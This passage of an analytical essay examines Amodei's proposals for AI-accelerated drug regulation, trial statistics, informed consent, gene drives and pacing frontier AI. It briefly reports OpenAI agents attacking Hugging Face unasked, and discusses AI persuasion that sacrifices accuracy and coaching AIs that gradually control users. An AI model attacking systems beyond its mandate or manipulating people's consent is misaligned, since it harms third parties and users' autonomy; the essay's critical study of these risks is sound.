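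He suggested that AI might help to improve the trial system, make human trials cheaper or less necessary, or create "new jurisdictions where clinical trials have less bureaucracy". He doesn't describe these jurisdictions. A country that competed for trials by requiring less paperwork might remove useless steps, but it might also attract companies whose plans other countries had rejected.

Australia already has a lighter system for early trials. Teslo explains in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a 2026 reply to Amodei, that an ethics committee reviews most of these trials and the sponsor then only has to notify the regulator. The regulator can inspect or stop a trial but doesn't review the science a second time. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones. The system saves time and still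 requires an independent human decision.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Amodei also worried that AI would discover drugs so quickly that "the pipeline will get jammed up". He expected the safety and efficacy of many new drugs to be "really crisp and clear", and thought they might not need all the "superstructure" that regulators built for drugs that barely work. He didn't expect regulators in rich countries to block the cures altogether, because it is hard to stop a clearly better product when there is a lot of money in it. He worried more about people in poor countries, where markets work less well.

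### What a model could replace

In June 2026 Amodei turned this worry into a list of requests. He asked regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI simulation and analysis in place of some experiments, so that they could adopt each method as soon as it worked. His main candidates are:

- Models of how a drug moves through the body and what it does there. If the body removes half of a drug every six hours, for example, a sixteenth is left after a day. Good predictions of this kind could help researchers choose a dose, so that a trial wouldn't need several groups of patients on different doses.
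- Predicted toxicology. Regulators usually want safety tests in two animal species before people take a drug. A model that had learned from past results might predict the harm directly.
- Synthetic control arms. In an ordinary trial, a control group takes a placebo or the existing treatment. A synthetic control arm replaces some or all of these patients with records of earlier patients, or with a model's prediction of how the treated patients would have done without the drug.
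- Surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure for strokes. AI could search large datasets for markers that predict the outcome reliably.

Preparing standards early is sensible because it commits nobody to accepting a method that doesn't work, but it is hard to know when a method does work. Teslo points out that most AI systems for drug development have been trained on data from cells and animals, and that good human data come from trials. A toxicity model would therefore be least reliable for a type of treatment that no one had tried before, and Amodei expects AI to invent entire new types.

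Synthetic control arms can also mislead when care has improved since the old records were made. Suppose 30 percent of patients with a disease used to die within a year, and better hospital care has cut this to 20 percent. If researchers gave a useless drug to today's patients and compared them with the old records, the drug would seem to save one patient in ten. An ordinary control group prevents this mistake because its members get today's care too. In 2022 the EMA endorsed a compromise, developed by the company Unlearn, that keeps a randomly chosen control group but uses a model's prediction for each patient so that the trial needs fewer patients.

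### Stricter rules for AI, faster approval for drugs

In the same June essay, Amodei asks for much tighter control of AI itself. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risk. Amodei bases this proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

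He treats the two differently because he thinks AI is likely to create new dangers very quickly, and nobody has experience handling them. Drug regulators' rules suit a slower pace of invention and are based on the expectation that most candidate drugs will fail or cause harm, which AI may make less likely. He therefore worries that governments will do too little about AI's dangers and regulate the drugs it discovers too heavily.

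He could add that a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it. If an AI model helps someone make a virus, people who never used the model may die, and no one can recall a stolen copy of it.

But the argument from inexperience also applies to some drugs. Amodei expects treatments that work very well "out of the blue", and regulators would have no experience with these either. He even calls drugs, cars and airplanes the best analogy for AI, because all of them can kill many people when poorly designed or operated.

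David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticizes Amodei's plan for the same reason Amodei criticizes the FDA, which is that it would cause delays. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he thinks an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". If a safety test delayed a model by six months, and that model would have discovered a cancer drug, patients would wait six months longer for the drug. Strict testing may still be right, since a catastrophe could do far more harm than the delay, but Amodei has to consider the harm from delays under his own plan as well as those the FDA causes.

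### Do better drugs need smaller trials?

Amodei's case for faster approval depends heavily on the claim that a drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial. For proving that the drug works, this is correct. Statisticians often measure an effect by *d*, the difference between the average results of the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

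*n* = 16/*d*²

This gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. (The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80 percent.) Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 400 patients in each group, but detecting an effect of 0.8 takes only 25.

The rule for safety is different. If none of *n* treated patients suffers a particular harm, such as liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases. The table combines the two rules.

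| Size of the effect (*d*) | Patients in each group | Possible rate of a harm that no treated patient suffered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 0.75 percent |
| 0.5 | 64 | 4.7 percent |
| 0.8 | 25 | 12 percent |

If AI made a drug four times as effective, its trial could be one-sixteenth the size, but the trial could then miss harms 16 times as common. If a drug destroyed the liver of one patient in 20, there would be a 28 percent chance of seeing no cases in a 25-patient trial.

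Amodei also expects AI to make drugs safer, which would make such harms rarer. He may be right, but a regulator can't justify a trial too small to test a drug's safety by assuming that the drug is safe. A company could give the drug to more patients without a control group, which would help reveal unusual harms. A control group is still necessary for common problems such as heart attacks, because some patients would have had a heart attack without the drug.

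Even when a drug works very well, proving its benefit can take a large trial. Pfizer's COVID vaccine was about 95 percent effective, but its main trial enrolled about 43,000 people because few people catch the disease in any given month. The result rested on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. Amodei uses the vaccine as an example of a slow approval, but it doesn't fit his explanation that trials are slow because drugs barely work.

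Teslo finds the same problem in osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. An unusually good test in rats predicts which drugs will work, and about 84 percent of Phase III trials for the disease succeed, compared with about 58 percent across all diseases. But fractures are infrequent, so a typical trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development. If AI made other drugs equally likely to succeed, trials for diseases that progress slowly might still take years, and companies might still avoid running them.

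### When a marker stands in for the patient

Surrogate endpoints would shorten trials, since researchers could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval programme has permitted a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in a further trial.

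A drug can improve the surrogate and still harm the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

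Accelerated approval has a mixed record in cancer. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in the journal *JAMA* on 46 uses of cancer drugs that were approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, further trials had shown that 20 of the 46 helped patients live longer or better. Companies had withdrawn 10, and the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such proof. Some of the other 26 may turn out to work, and patients got the 20 useful treatments sooner.

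Amodei thinks surrogates are particularly important for ageing and diseases such as Alzheimer's. In 2021 the FDA gave the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab accelerated approval based on a surrogate, its clearance of a protein called amyloid from the brain, although nearly all of the agency's outside advisers had judged the evidence of benefit inadequate. Its maker abandoned it in 2024. Another drug, lecanemab, greatly reduced amyloid in an 18-month trial, but the benefit to patients was small. It slowed their decline by 27 percent, or 0.45 points on an 18-point scale.

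AI could make this problem worse. An AI that searched millions of molecules for the one that best improved a marker might well find one that changed only the marker. In his 2024 essay, Amodei asked for markers of ageing that are "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

The surrogates a regulator accepts also affect which diseases companies study. Teslo cites a 2015 analysis that found blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA had accepted short-term surrogates in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. A regulator that accepted a marker of ageing would thus lead companies to study ageing more, even if nobody had asked it to set research priorities.

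### The cost of waiting

People also die when approval is delayed, but these deaths are hard to count because nobody knows which ones an earlier approval would have prevented. Moderna gave its COVID vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, and the FDA authorized it in December. If the agency had acted after two months, as Amodei suggests, it would have authorized the vaccine in mid-May. Between then and mid-December, COVID killed more than 200,000 Americans. Approval in May couldn't have saved all of them, because factories needed months to produce enough doses, but it might have saved many.

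In *My vaccine crackpottery*, Aaronson argues that governments should have paid for mass production months earlier and allowed challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the virus. Early production is easier to justify because it risks money rather than health. A challenge trial with perhaps only 100 volunteers could show within weeks that a very effective vaccine worked. But if 50 of them had the vaccine and suffered no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be 6 percent, which is far too high for a vaccine given to billions of healthy people.

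Dying patients may reasonably accept much more risk. Seliger (2024), a blogger with cancer who wrote about the struggle to get into trials, suggested that an entrepreneur who had died of a brain tumour might be among "the dead at the hands of slow FDA".

Suppose a cancer kills 60 percent of patients within a year and a new drug reduces this to 20 percent. Even if the drug killed another 12 percent through a harm that a 25-patient trial had missed, patients would still be much better off taking it. The same uncertainty would rule out a baldness cure, or a drug that healthy people would take for decades to slow their ageing. Amodei's argument for speed is therefore good for deadly diseases without a treatment, but weak for the parts of his list that concern appearance, everyday mood and a lifespan of 150 years.

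### Regulators in late 2026

The FDA began to loosen its rules before Amodei published his June essay. In February, Makary and Prasad (2026), then the agency's commissioner and one of his top deputies, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA would by default require one rigorous trial for a new drug instead of two. They put the cost of a single trial at $30 million to $150 million. Companies must also supply supporting evidence, which can come from animal studies, related diseases or the way the drug works, according to BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026).

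The FDA's decision to drop its two-study requirement is a smaller change than it sounds. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that the law hasn't required two trials since 1997. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reports that roughly 60 percent of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years won approval on a single study. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's former drug director, expects the new policy to affect mainly drugs for common diseases.

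A second trial guards against lucky results. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. If 1,000 drugs reached their final trials and 400 were useless, about ten of the useless drugs would pass one trial, and probably none would pass two. If AI cut the number of useless drugs to 100, only two or three would pass a single trial. So Amodei has a point that regulators could relax if drug candidates became much better. To see whether they had, regulators could track how often AI-designed drugs succeed in Phase III, and relax once the record justified it.

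One larger trial can also reduce the role of luck, but it can't correct a flaw in its own design. European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* reports Makary and Prasad's reply that badly designed studies mislead no matter how many there are. This is true, though a second team might avoid the first team's mistake. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that he had worked on drugs with a great first study and a weaker second one.

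The FDA has also told staff to use AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), it issued draft guidance in February on therapies tailored to individual patients. It also offers one-month reviews for drugs that serve "national interests". A standard review takes about ten months, so this saves around nine months of the seven or eight years that Amodei gives for the whole process.

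How fast the FDA acts currently depends a good deal on who is in charge. According to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Makary and Prasad made approval easier for most drugs but promised to be stricter with vaccines. In February the agency refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, then reversed itself a week later. In his plan for AI models, Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His list of drug reforms includes no such protection, although he wants regulators to consider a "radical and flexible" approval process, which would give officials even more discretion.

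The agency may also have too few staff to handle the many new drugs Amodei predicts. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the FDA is still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. Makary has resigned, and the White House withdrew a nominee to replace him in November. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, writes that some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term. Writing the standards Amodei wants for simulated evidence will also take experienced people.

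In Europe, the EMA has started to accept AI methods one at a time. In March 2025 it endorsed a tool that helps pathologists judge liver biopsies in trials. Amodei's standards could extend this kind of narrow, tested use. The European Commission has also proposed cutting the EMA's standard assessment from 210 days to 180, as part of a wider reform that the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed on in December 2025. But the 30 days saved are about 1 percent of seven or eight years, and most of the remaining time goes into trials, so faster assessment alone can't achieve the speed that Amodei wants.

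### How far AI-designed drugs have got

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one of the most advanced drugs to come from AI. The disease gradually scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* gives the results of an early trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres among those who took 60 milligrams once a day, and had fallen by 20.3 millilitres among those on the placebo.

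This is promising but far from conclusive. Only 18 patients took that dose, so a harm that none of them suffered could still affect about one patient in six. Lung capacity is also a surrogate measure, though a much more direct one than a protein in the brain.

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase III trial. The trial will enroll 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. With 160 patients in each group, it could detect an effect of about 0.3 by the formula above. A trial of this size suits a drug with a modest effect, although Insilico may also want enough patients to study safety. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III under favourable conditions, which would be in 2029 or 2030.

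Insilico calls this the first Phase III trial of a drug from generative AI. On a looser definition of AI-designed drugs, Takeda's zasocitinib was earlier. It came from physics-based computer modelling combined with machine learning, and had succeeded in Phase III trials for psoriasis by December 2025. Other drugs found with the help of AI have failed. In 2025, for example, Recursion dropped REC-994, its drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, because longer follow-up didn't confirm the early signs of benefit.

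Insilico also reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's age from markers in the body. Amodei hopes markers like these will speed up research on ageing. But no trial has shown that a drug that lowers biological age on these clocks makes people live longer, so a regulator that accepted them as evidence today would be guessing about whether the drug extends life.

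### Which approvals would stay with people

Amodei addresses his requests to the FDA and the EMA, whose officials, not an AI, would still decide which drugs to permit. But he would let AI models supply much of the evidence for those decisions. He also wants governments to be able to block AI models.

| Question | Main evidence today | What a model might supply | Who would still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
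| Is the drug safe enough to try in people? | Animal tests | A prediction of toxicity | Regulators and ethics committees |
| What dose should patients take? | Trials of several doses | A predicted dose | Researchers, with regulators' agreement |
| Does the drug work better than no drug? | A control group | Predicted results for some or all of that group | Regulators |
| Will patients live longer or feel better? | Years of follow-up | A surrogate that AI has helped to validate | Regulators |
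| Do the benefits justify the risks? | All of the above | Nothing in Amodei's proposals | Regulators |

People should keep answering the last question even if the predictions become excellent, because it requires judging how much risk is worth taking for a longer life or a better mood. Volunteers and patients would also still decide whether to take the drug.

For the other questions, the most important human decision would be whether to trust the model. If a regulator accepted a toxicity model, the model's predictions could replace animal tests for thousands of compounds, and a single fault could affect all of them. The regulator could keep testing a random sample in animals, but this might miss a rare fault. If the model wrongly passed one compound in 200, a sample of 50 would have only about a 22 percent chance of including a mistake.

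Officials would need time and expertise to review discoveries well. If an FDA reviewer had too many applications and worked from a company's AI-simulated evidence and a summary by the agency's own AI, the reviewer would have a formal veto but little real control, like the overloaded reviewers at the fictional research company.

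## Whose consent do the essays seek?

A regulator's approval lets doctors offer a drug, but the patient still has to agree to take it. Her agreement means little if she doesn't know what she is agreeing to or can't refuse. Amodei accepts this for choices that affect one person. But some of the changes he and Altman look forward to would also affect people who can't refuse them, such as children who don't exist yet, villagers living among altered mosquitoes, and everyone who would have to live through a century of science in ten years.

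### The parts of informed consent

The usual definition of informed consent comes from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979. Congress had set up the commission after a scandal over the Tuskegee study. For 40 years, government doctors had followed about 400 Black men with syphilis, let them believe they were receiving treatment, and kept penicillin from them after it became the standard cure. The commission wanted researchers to give volunteers information, make sure they understood it, and leave the choice voluntary. Volunteers must also know that they can withdraw at any time. That makes four parts:

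- Disclosure: the person learns what will happen, what the risks and hoped-for benefits are, and what else she could do.
- Understanding: she grasps what she has heard.
- Voluntariness: nobody obtains her agreement through threats, improper rewards or undue pressure.
- Freedom to refuse: she can say no, or change her mind later, and it makes a difference.

In a doctor's office, people who agree voluntarily could usually also have refused, but that isn't always true elsewhere. A villager might, under no pressure, welcome a plan to release altered mosquitoes and still have had no way to stop it.

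### Volunteers and patients

Trial volunteers have the strongest protection, because an ethics board checks the consent form before anyone signs it, but they often misunderstand parts of the trial. Tam and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades*, combined 103 studies and found that about three-quarters of volunteers understood they could withdraw. Only about half understood randomization, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment. An AI could help a lot by explaining the trial in the volunteer's own language, asking her questions to find out what she had missed, and going over it again at any hour if she was worried.

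AI might make disclosure harder by designing drugs whose workings nobody understands, but patients could still consent if they knew roughly what the drugs would do to them. Patients consented to aspirin on that basis for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Disclosure is harder when nobody knows a drug's effects either. In a footnote, Amodei points out that scientists might double the human lifespan within five to ten years and not know it yet, since the people taking the treatment would still have to live that long. A healthy 40-year-old could consent to such a drug if her doctor told her plainly that nobody knew whether it worked, but not if the doctor presented it as proven.

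Some patients can't give consent in the ordinary way. Amodei hopes AI will find treatments for severe intellectual disabilities and for psychopathy, perhaps by making the adult brain more plastic so that doctors could reshape it. He is very uncertain that this is possible. If it is, a person with a severe disability might not understand the proposal, and a psychopath might understand it but not want to feel empathy. The Belmont commission thought researchers should respect the objections of people with limited capacity, unless the research offered a therapy they couldn't get elsewhere. A new cure would nearly always meet that exception, so the protection would be weakest for the most radical treatments.

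Even if the psychopath thanked his doctors afterwards, his gratitude would be poor evidence that he would have agreed to the treatment, because a treatment that changes what someone values can also make them grateful for it.

### Refusal as a problem

In a passage of his 2024 essay headed "The opt-out problem", Amodei compares people who refuse AI's benefits, including patients, to the anti-vaccine movement and to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He fears that the people least able to make good decisions will refuse the technologies that would improve their decisions. They would then fall further behind and might end up as a "dystopian underclass".

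He doesn't think it is "ethically okay to coerce people", so he proposes to increase their scientific understanding instead, perhaps with help from AI. This commits him to accepting that some people will die of diseases that doctors could have cured.

The comparison with vaccines fits only part of his list. A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so roughly 93 percent of people must be immune to stop an outbreak (1 − 1/15). Refusing the vaccine puts neighbours at risk, which is why many countries require it for school, whereas refusing a cancer drug or a 150-year life mostly affects the person who refuses and her family. Calling both refusals an opt-out problem suggests that society has a similar interest in changing both people's minds.

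It is also hard to say who is "least able to make good decisions" without looking at what they decide. If refusing the technology counts as a sign of bad judgement, nobody could have a good reason to refuse.

The Tuskegee study gave many people a good reason to distrust doctors. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that the study's exposure in 1972 made older Black men avoid doctors and cut their life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. Their distrust was reasonable but still shortened their lives, so Amodei is right to care about refusals. But it came from something true they had learned about the doctors, not from a lack of scientific understanding, so teaching them biology wouldn't have addressed it.

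Amodei expects the problem to "peter out" because most people eventually adopt new health and consumer technologies. He also expects intelligence to find ways, "within ethical limits", around human constraints such as people's reluctance to change their habits. Consent has to be one of those limits, because an AI that found a way around it would remove a protection, even if that sped up research.

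### When does explaining become pressure?

For most of a conversation, explaining a drug to someone can look just like talking her into taking it. There is good evidence that AI can explain. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,000 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. A fact-checker who examined a sample of the AI's claims found almost all of them true.

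There is also good evidence that AI can persuade people of many other things. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity is a much smaller decision than taking a drug, and there is nothing wrong with winning someone over with good reasons. But in 2025 Hackenburg's team reported in *Science* that, in experiments with about 77,000 people, the training and instructions that made AI more persuasive on political issues also tended to make its claims less accurate.

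Suppose 1,000 people are eligible for a drug against ageing, and 600 of them would want it if they understood everything doctors know and don't know about it. An AI trained to help people understand the drug would lead about 600 to take it. An AI trained to maximize the number of users might persuade 900, including 300 who would have refused if they had understood it. Anyone who measured the opt-out problem by counting refusals would think the second AI had done far better.

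Such a system should therefore be judged by testing what people understood afterwards and checking whether the AI ever advised anyone against the drug, not by counting refusals. It also matters whether the AI accepts a refusal. A system that raises the subject every evening until the patient gives in is pressuring her, even if everything it says is true.

The patient should also know who owns the AI and whether that company profits from the drug. Doctors can have conflicts of interest too, but each doctor sees one patient at a time, while a single model could influence all its users in the same way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei himself drew attention to the influence AI companies could have over "tens or hundreds of millions of users". Anthropic now has drug programmes as well as a chatbot, so it would make sense for someone else to provide the AI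 that explains Anthropic's drugs to patients.

Pressure can also build without anyone intending it. In 2024, Amodei liked the idea of an "AI coach" that studies how you deal with people and helps you become the best version of yourself. In his January essay, he imagined people "puppeted" by an AI that watches their every move and tells them what to do and say at all times. They might live well but have no freedom or pride in their achievements. The coach could come to control its user in this way through small steps, each of which the user accepts. Amodei attributes this kind of danger to ordinary business incentives and "nominally consensual transactions".

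"Nominally" is accurate, because a person can click "yes" 50 times a day without ever agreeing to the life that results. He proposes making sure that AI models have their users' long-term interests at heart, in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. That would help, but users would still be relying on the company's idea of their interests.

### Biological freedom and the child

Amodei defines biological freedom as the idea that everyone should be able "to choose what they want to become". Altman also appeals to individual choice, predicting that many people will live much as they do now, while some will probably decide to "plug in", apparently to a computer. Individual choice is attractive when an adult is deciding about her own body. People already dye their hair, have laser eye surgery and take contraceptive pills, and it would be odd to require society's permission for these.

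The choice is less free when people compete. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and a brain implant puts anyone who has it ahead of everyone who doesn't. The first applicant with an implant is sure of a job. If all 100 get one, each is back to a 1 in 10 chance, but anyone who refused would have almost none. Altman writes of AI's achievements that wonders "become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum needed to compete. If that happened to implants, nobody would force people to get them, but those who refused could lose their careers.

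Amodei includes reproduction in biological freedom, but reproductive choices always involve somebody else. He expects much better embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease. A clinic fertilizes several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA, and lets the parents choose which embryo to implant. If both parents carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills children before age five, each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of developing it, and the clinic can test for which embryos will.

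Most mental illness is different, because many genes each contribute a little. Suppose screening cut the risk of schizophrenia from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Among 200 couples who used it, on average one child would avoid the illness because of the screening, one would still develop it, and 198 would not have developed it anyway. Amodei also warns that parents might unknowingly select against good traits that share genes with the illness, but adds that recent studies suggest these links may be weaker than scientists thought. Until researchers measure these links, a clinic can't fully inform even the parents.

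The child can't consent. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed why this matters less than it seems when parents choose between embryos. If they had picked another embryo, this child would never have existed, so she can hardly complain that they made her worse off. Parfit's argument doesn't cover editing, which changes the embryo that will become her.

He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The girls had no say, and the consent form their parents signed misleadingly described the work as an AIDS vaccine project. Amodei discusses gene editing mainly as a cure for "existing people", which is a much safer use, and most of those people can be asked for their consent.

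Parents already decide many things for children who can't, and the usual test is whether the decision serves the child's interests. Sparing a child Tay-Sachs passes easily, since it is hard to imagine anyone wanting the disease. Choosing a child's appearance or giving her a calm temperament is harder to justify, because the choice may suit her parents when she might have preferred to be fierce. In that case the parents' biological freedom has reduced hers, because they have chosen part of what she will become.

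### Mosquitoes and villages

More than 600,000 people die of malaria every year, most of them children under five, according to Scientific American's *Gene Drives Could Fight Malaria and Other Global Killers*. Gene drives, one of the mosquito methods Amodei likes, could end these deaths with "one or a few centralized actions".

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If *q* is the drive's share of all the copies of that gene in a population, then after one generation of random mating its share is

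*q*′ = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

This assumes that the copying never fails and that the drive doesn't harm the mosquito. Starting from 1 percent, the drive would reach about 27 percent after five generations and more than 99 percent after nine, while an ordinary gene would stay at 1 percent. At one generation a month, nine generations take less than a year. A drive meant to wipe out mosquitoes has to harm them, which slows it down, and real mosquitoes don't mix evenly across a continent. But in 2018 a team at Imperial College London used a drive that makes females sterile, and its caged mosquito populations collapsed within 7 to 11 generations.

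Nobody who lives among the mosquitoes can opt out. Requiring everyone's agreement wouldn't work, because even if each person had a 99.9 percent chance of saying yes, a village of 1,000 would agree unanimously about 37 percent of the time, and a town of 10,000 about once in 22,000 attempts. So communities have to decide through representatives or some kind of majority, and some people will get a result they opposed, whether the drive is approved or refused. Parents who want the mosquitoes gone can't opt out of malaria if their neighbours refuse the drive.

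Center for Health Security (2022) expected the first gene drive release to come from the work of Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College. It noted the group's extensive efforts to be open and win acceptance, but warned that nobody can ever fully describe or eliminate the risks, such as a drive crossing into closely related species.

Target Malaria started working with a national research institute in Burkina Faso in 2012. The project's staff spent years in the village of Bana before they released any mosquitoes. They held meetings, showed villagers the laboratory mosquitoes, and worked on a glossary, because the local language had no ready words for concepts such as genes. People who let researchers collect mosquitoes in their homes gave individual consent. For the release, the project sought the agreement of the village as a whole. In July 2019 it released several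 thousand genetically altered male mosquitoes in Bana. They were sterile and had no gene drive, so the alteration could not spread.

In 2018 the ETC Group, which campaigns against this kind of technology, made a film called *A Question of Consent*, in which local people complained that the project hadn't properly informed or consulted them. The group had its own aims in choosing whom to film, but some people can feel left out even when their village as a whole agrees. That same year, the countries in the UN's biodiversity convention called for seeking the free, prior and informed consent of local communities before a gene drive release, where appropriate, but they left much room to decide when it is appropriate.

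In August 2025 Target Malaria released a second type of altered mosquito in Burkina Faso, again without a gene drive and with permission from the national authorities. Less than two weeks later, the government ordered it to stop all its work in the country. The military government had taken power in 2022, so neither the earlier permission nor the order clearly showed whether the people consented.

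The order had an effect because these mosquitoes couldn't establish themselves. An order issued after a working gene drive had spread would come too late. A community can't change its mind as one person can unless researchers build that option into the mosquito. Kevin Esvelt, who helped to invent the CRISPR gene drive and whom Amodei thanks for commenting on his essay, has worked on a version that runs out after some generations. With that version, a district could decide mainly for itself, although it would have to repeat the release.

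An ordinary gene drive would spread across borders, so a village in Burkina Faso would partly be deciding for people in Mali. Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* quotes Fredros Okumu, a mosquito biologist in Tanzania, who says that getting to zero cases will take "something that is transformational", as mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides. African scientists like him have a stronger claim to be heard than an AI company in San Francisco, but neither he nor the company can consent on behalf of everyone in Africa.

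Works in Progress' *The ultra-selfish gene* (2024) argues against waiting. It says humanity discovered how to get rid of malaria ten years earlier and left the method unused, "sentencing millions of children to an early and preventable death". That overstates how ready the method was, since scientists only proposed the CRISPR gene drive in 2014 and first collapsed a caged population of mosquitoes with one in 2018. Still, if a drive would work, each month of delay means about 50,000 deaths, and a consultation that lasts years has to do enough good to justify them.

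Amodei observes in the opt-out passage that people rarely block technologies they can choose individually. The ones that get held up, like nuclear power, depend on collective political decisions. Gene drives do too, and because they rely on a central action, one refusal can stop the whole project, as it did in Burkina Faso.

### Who agrees to the pace?

Hundreds of new treatments in a few years, along with new jobs and new weapons, would change the lives of people who used none of them. Amodei wrote in a footnote in 2024 that "there's only so much change people can handle at once". He thought the pace he described was probably close to the limit of what society could absorb without extreme turbulence. He gave no evidence for where that limit is, and it surely differs between a patient waiting for a cure and a translator about to lose her job. Even if he is right about how much change people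 can bear, they may not want that much.

By September 2026 he had concluded that AI itself was moving too fast. The argument of *We Must Pace the Frontier* goes roughly as follows:

1. AI has begun to help build its successors, so its abilities are growing faster than before.
2. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. More capable agents with the same fault could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and they might exist within 6 to 12 months.
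3. Researchers can learn a great deal about safety from today's models, but they need time.
4. If slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels, and researchers used it well, the risk would fall greatly.
5. So AI companies should admit outside evaluators and agree on common limits, and democratic governments should try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

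The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the full sentence about the extra year or two, which shows that the time is for safety research. The public could also use an extra year to discuss how quickly it wants to change, but Amodei doesn't ask for the time for that purpose. He needs the agreement of the heads of other companies and governments.

Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal, President Trump rejected it, and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". This is awkward for anyone who thinks elected governments should decide the pace. Americans elected Trump, who chose speed, but they hadn't voted on that question, and people in other countries, who would also live with the results, had no vote.

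The slowdown has been small so far. In the sequel of 30 November, Amodei promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future AI more capable. He called this a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly inadequate. Twenty-six such waits would add up to one year, and the six generations of Claude that Häggström imagines would bring only 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement, because he thinks safety research needs many years.

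Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, which leaves the judgement with Anthropic. He also wants laws. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei lists five elements as the minimum for any effective legislation, and that he says the risks depend on the societies that govern AI as well as on its builders.

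To agree to anything, the public also needs honest information. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a remark Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Evaluators inside the company could improve on that, provided they are free to publish what they find.

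The slowness of political institutions is another obstacle. In June, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The worry is fair for legislatures, but in the book the trees deliberate for three days and still march in time to defeat the enemy, because they were consulted before the forest was gone.

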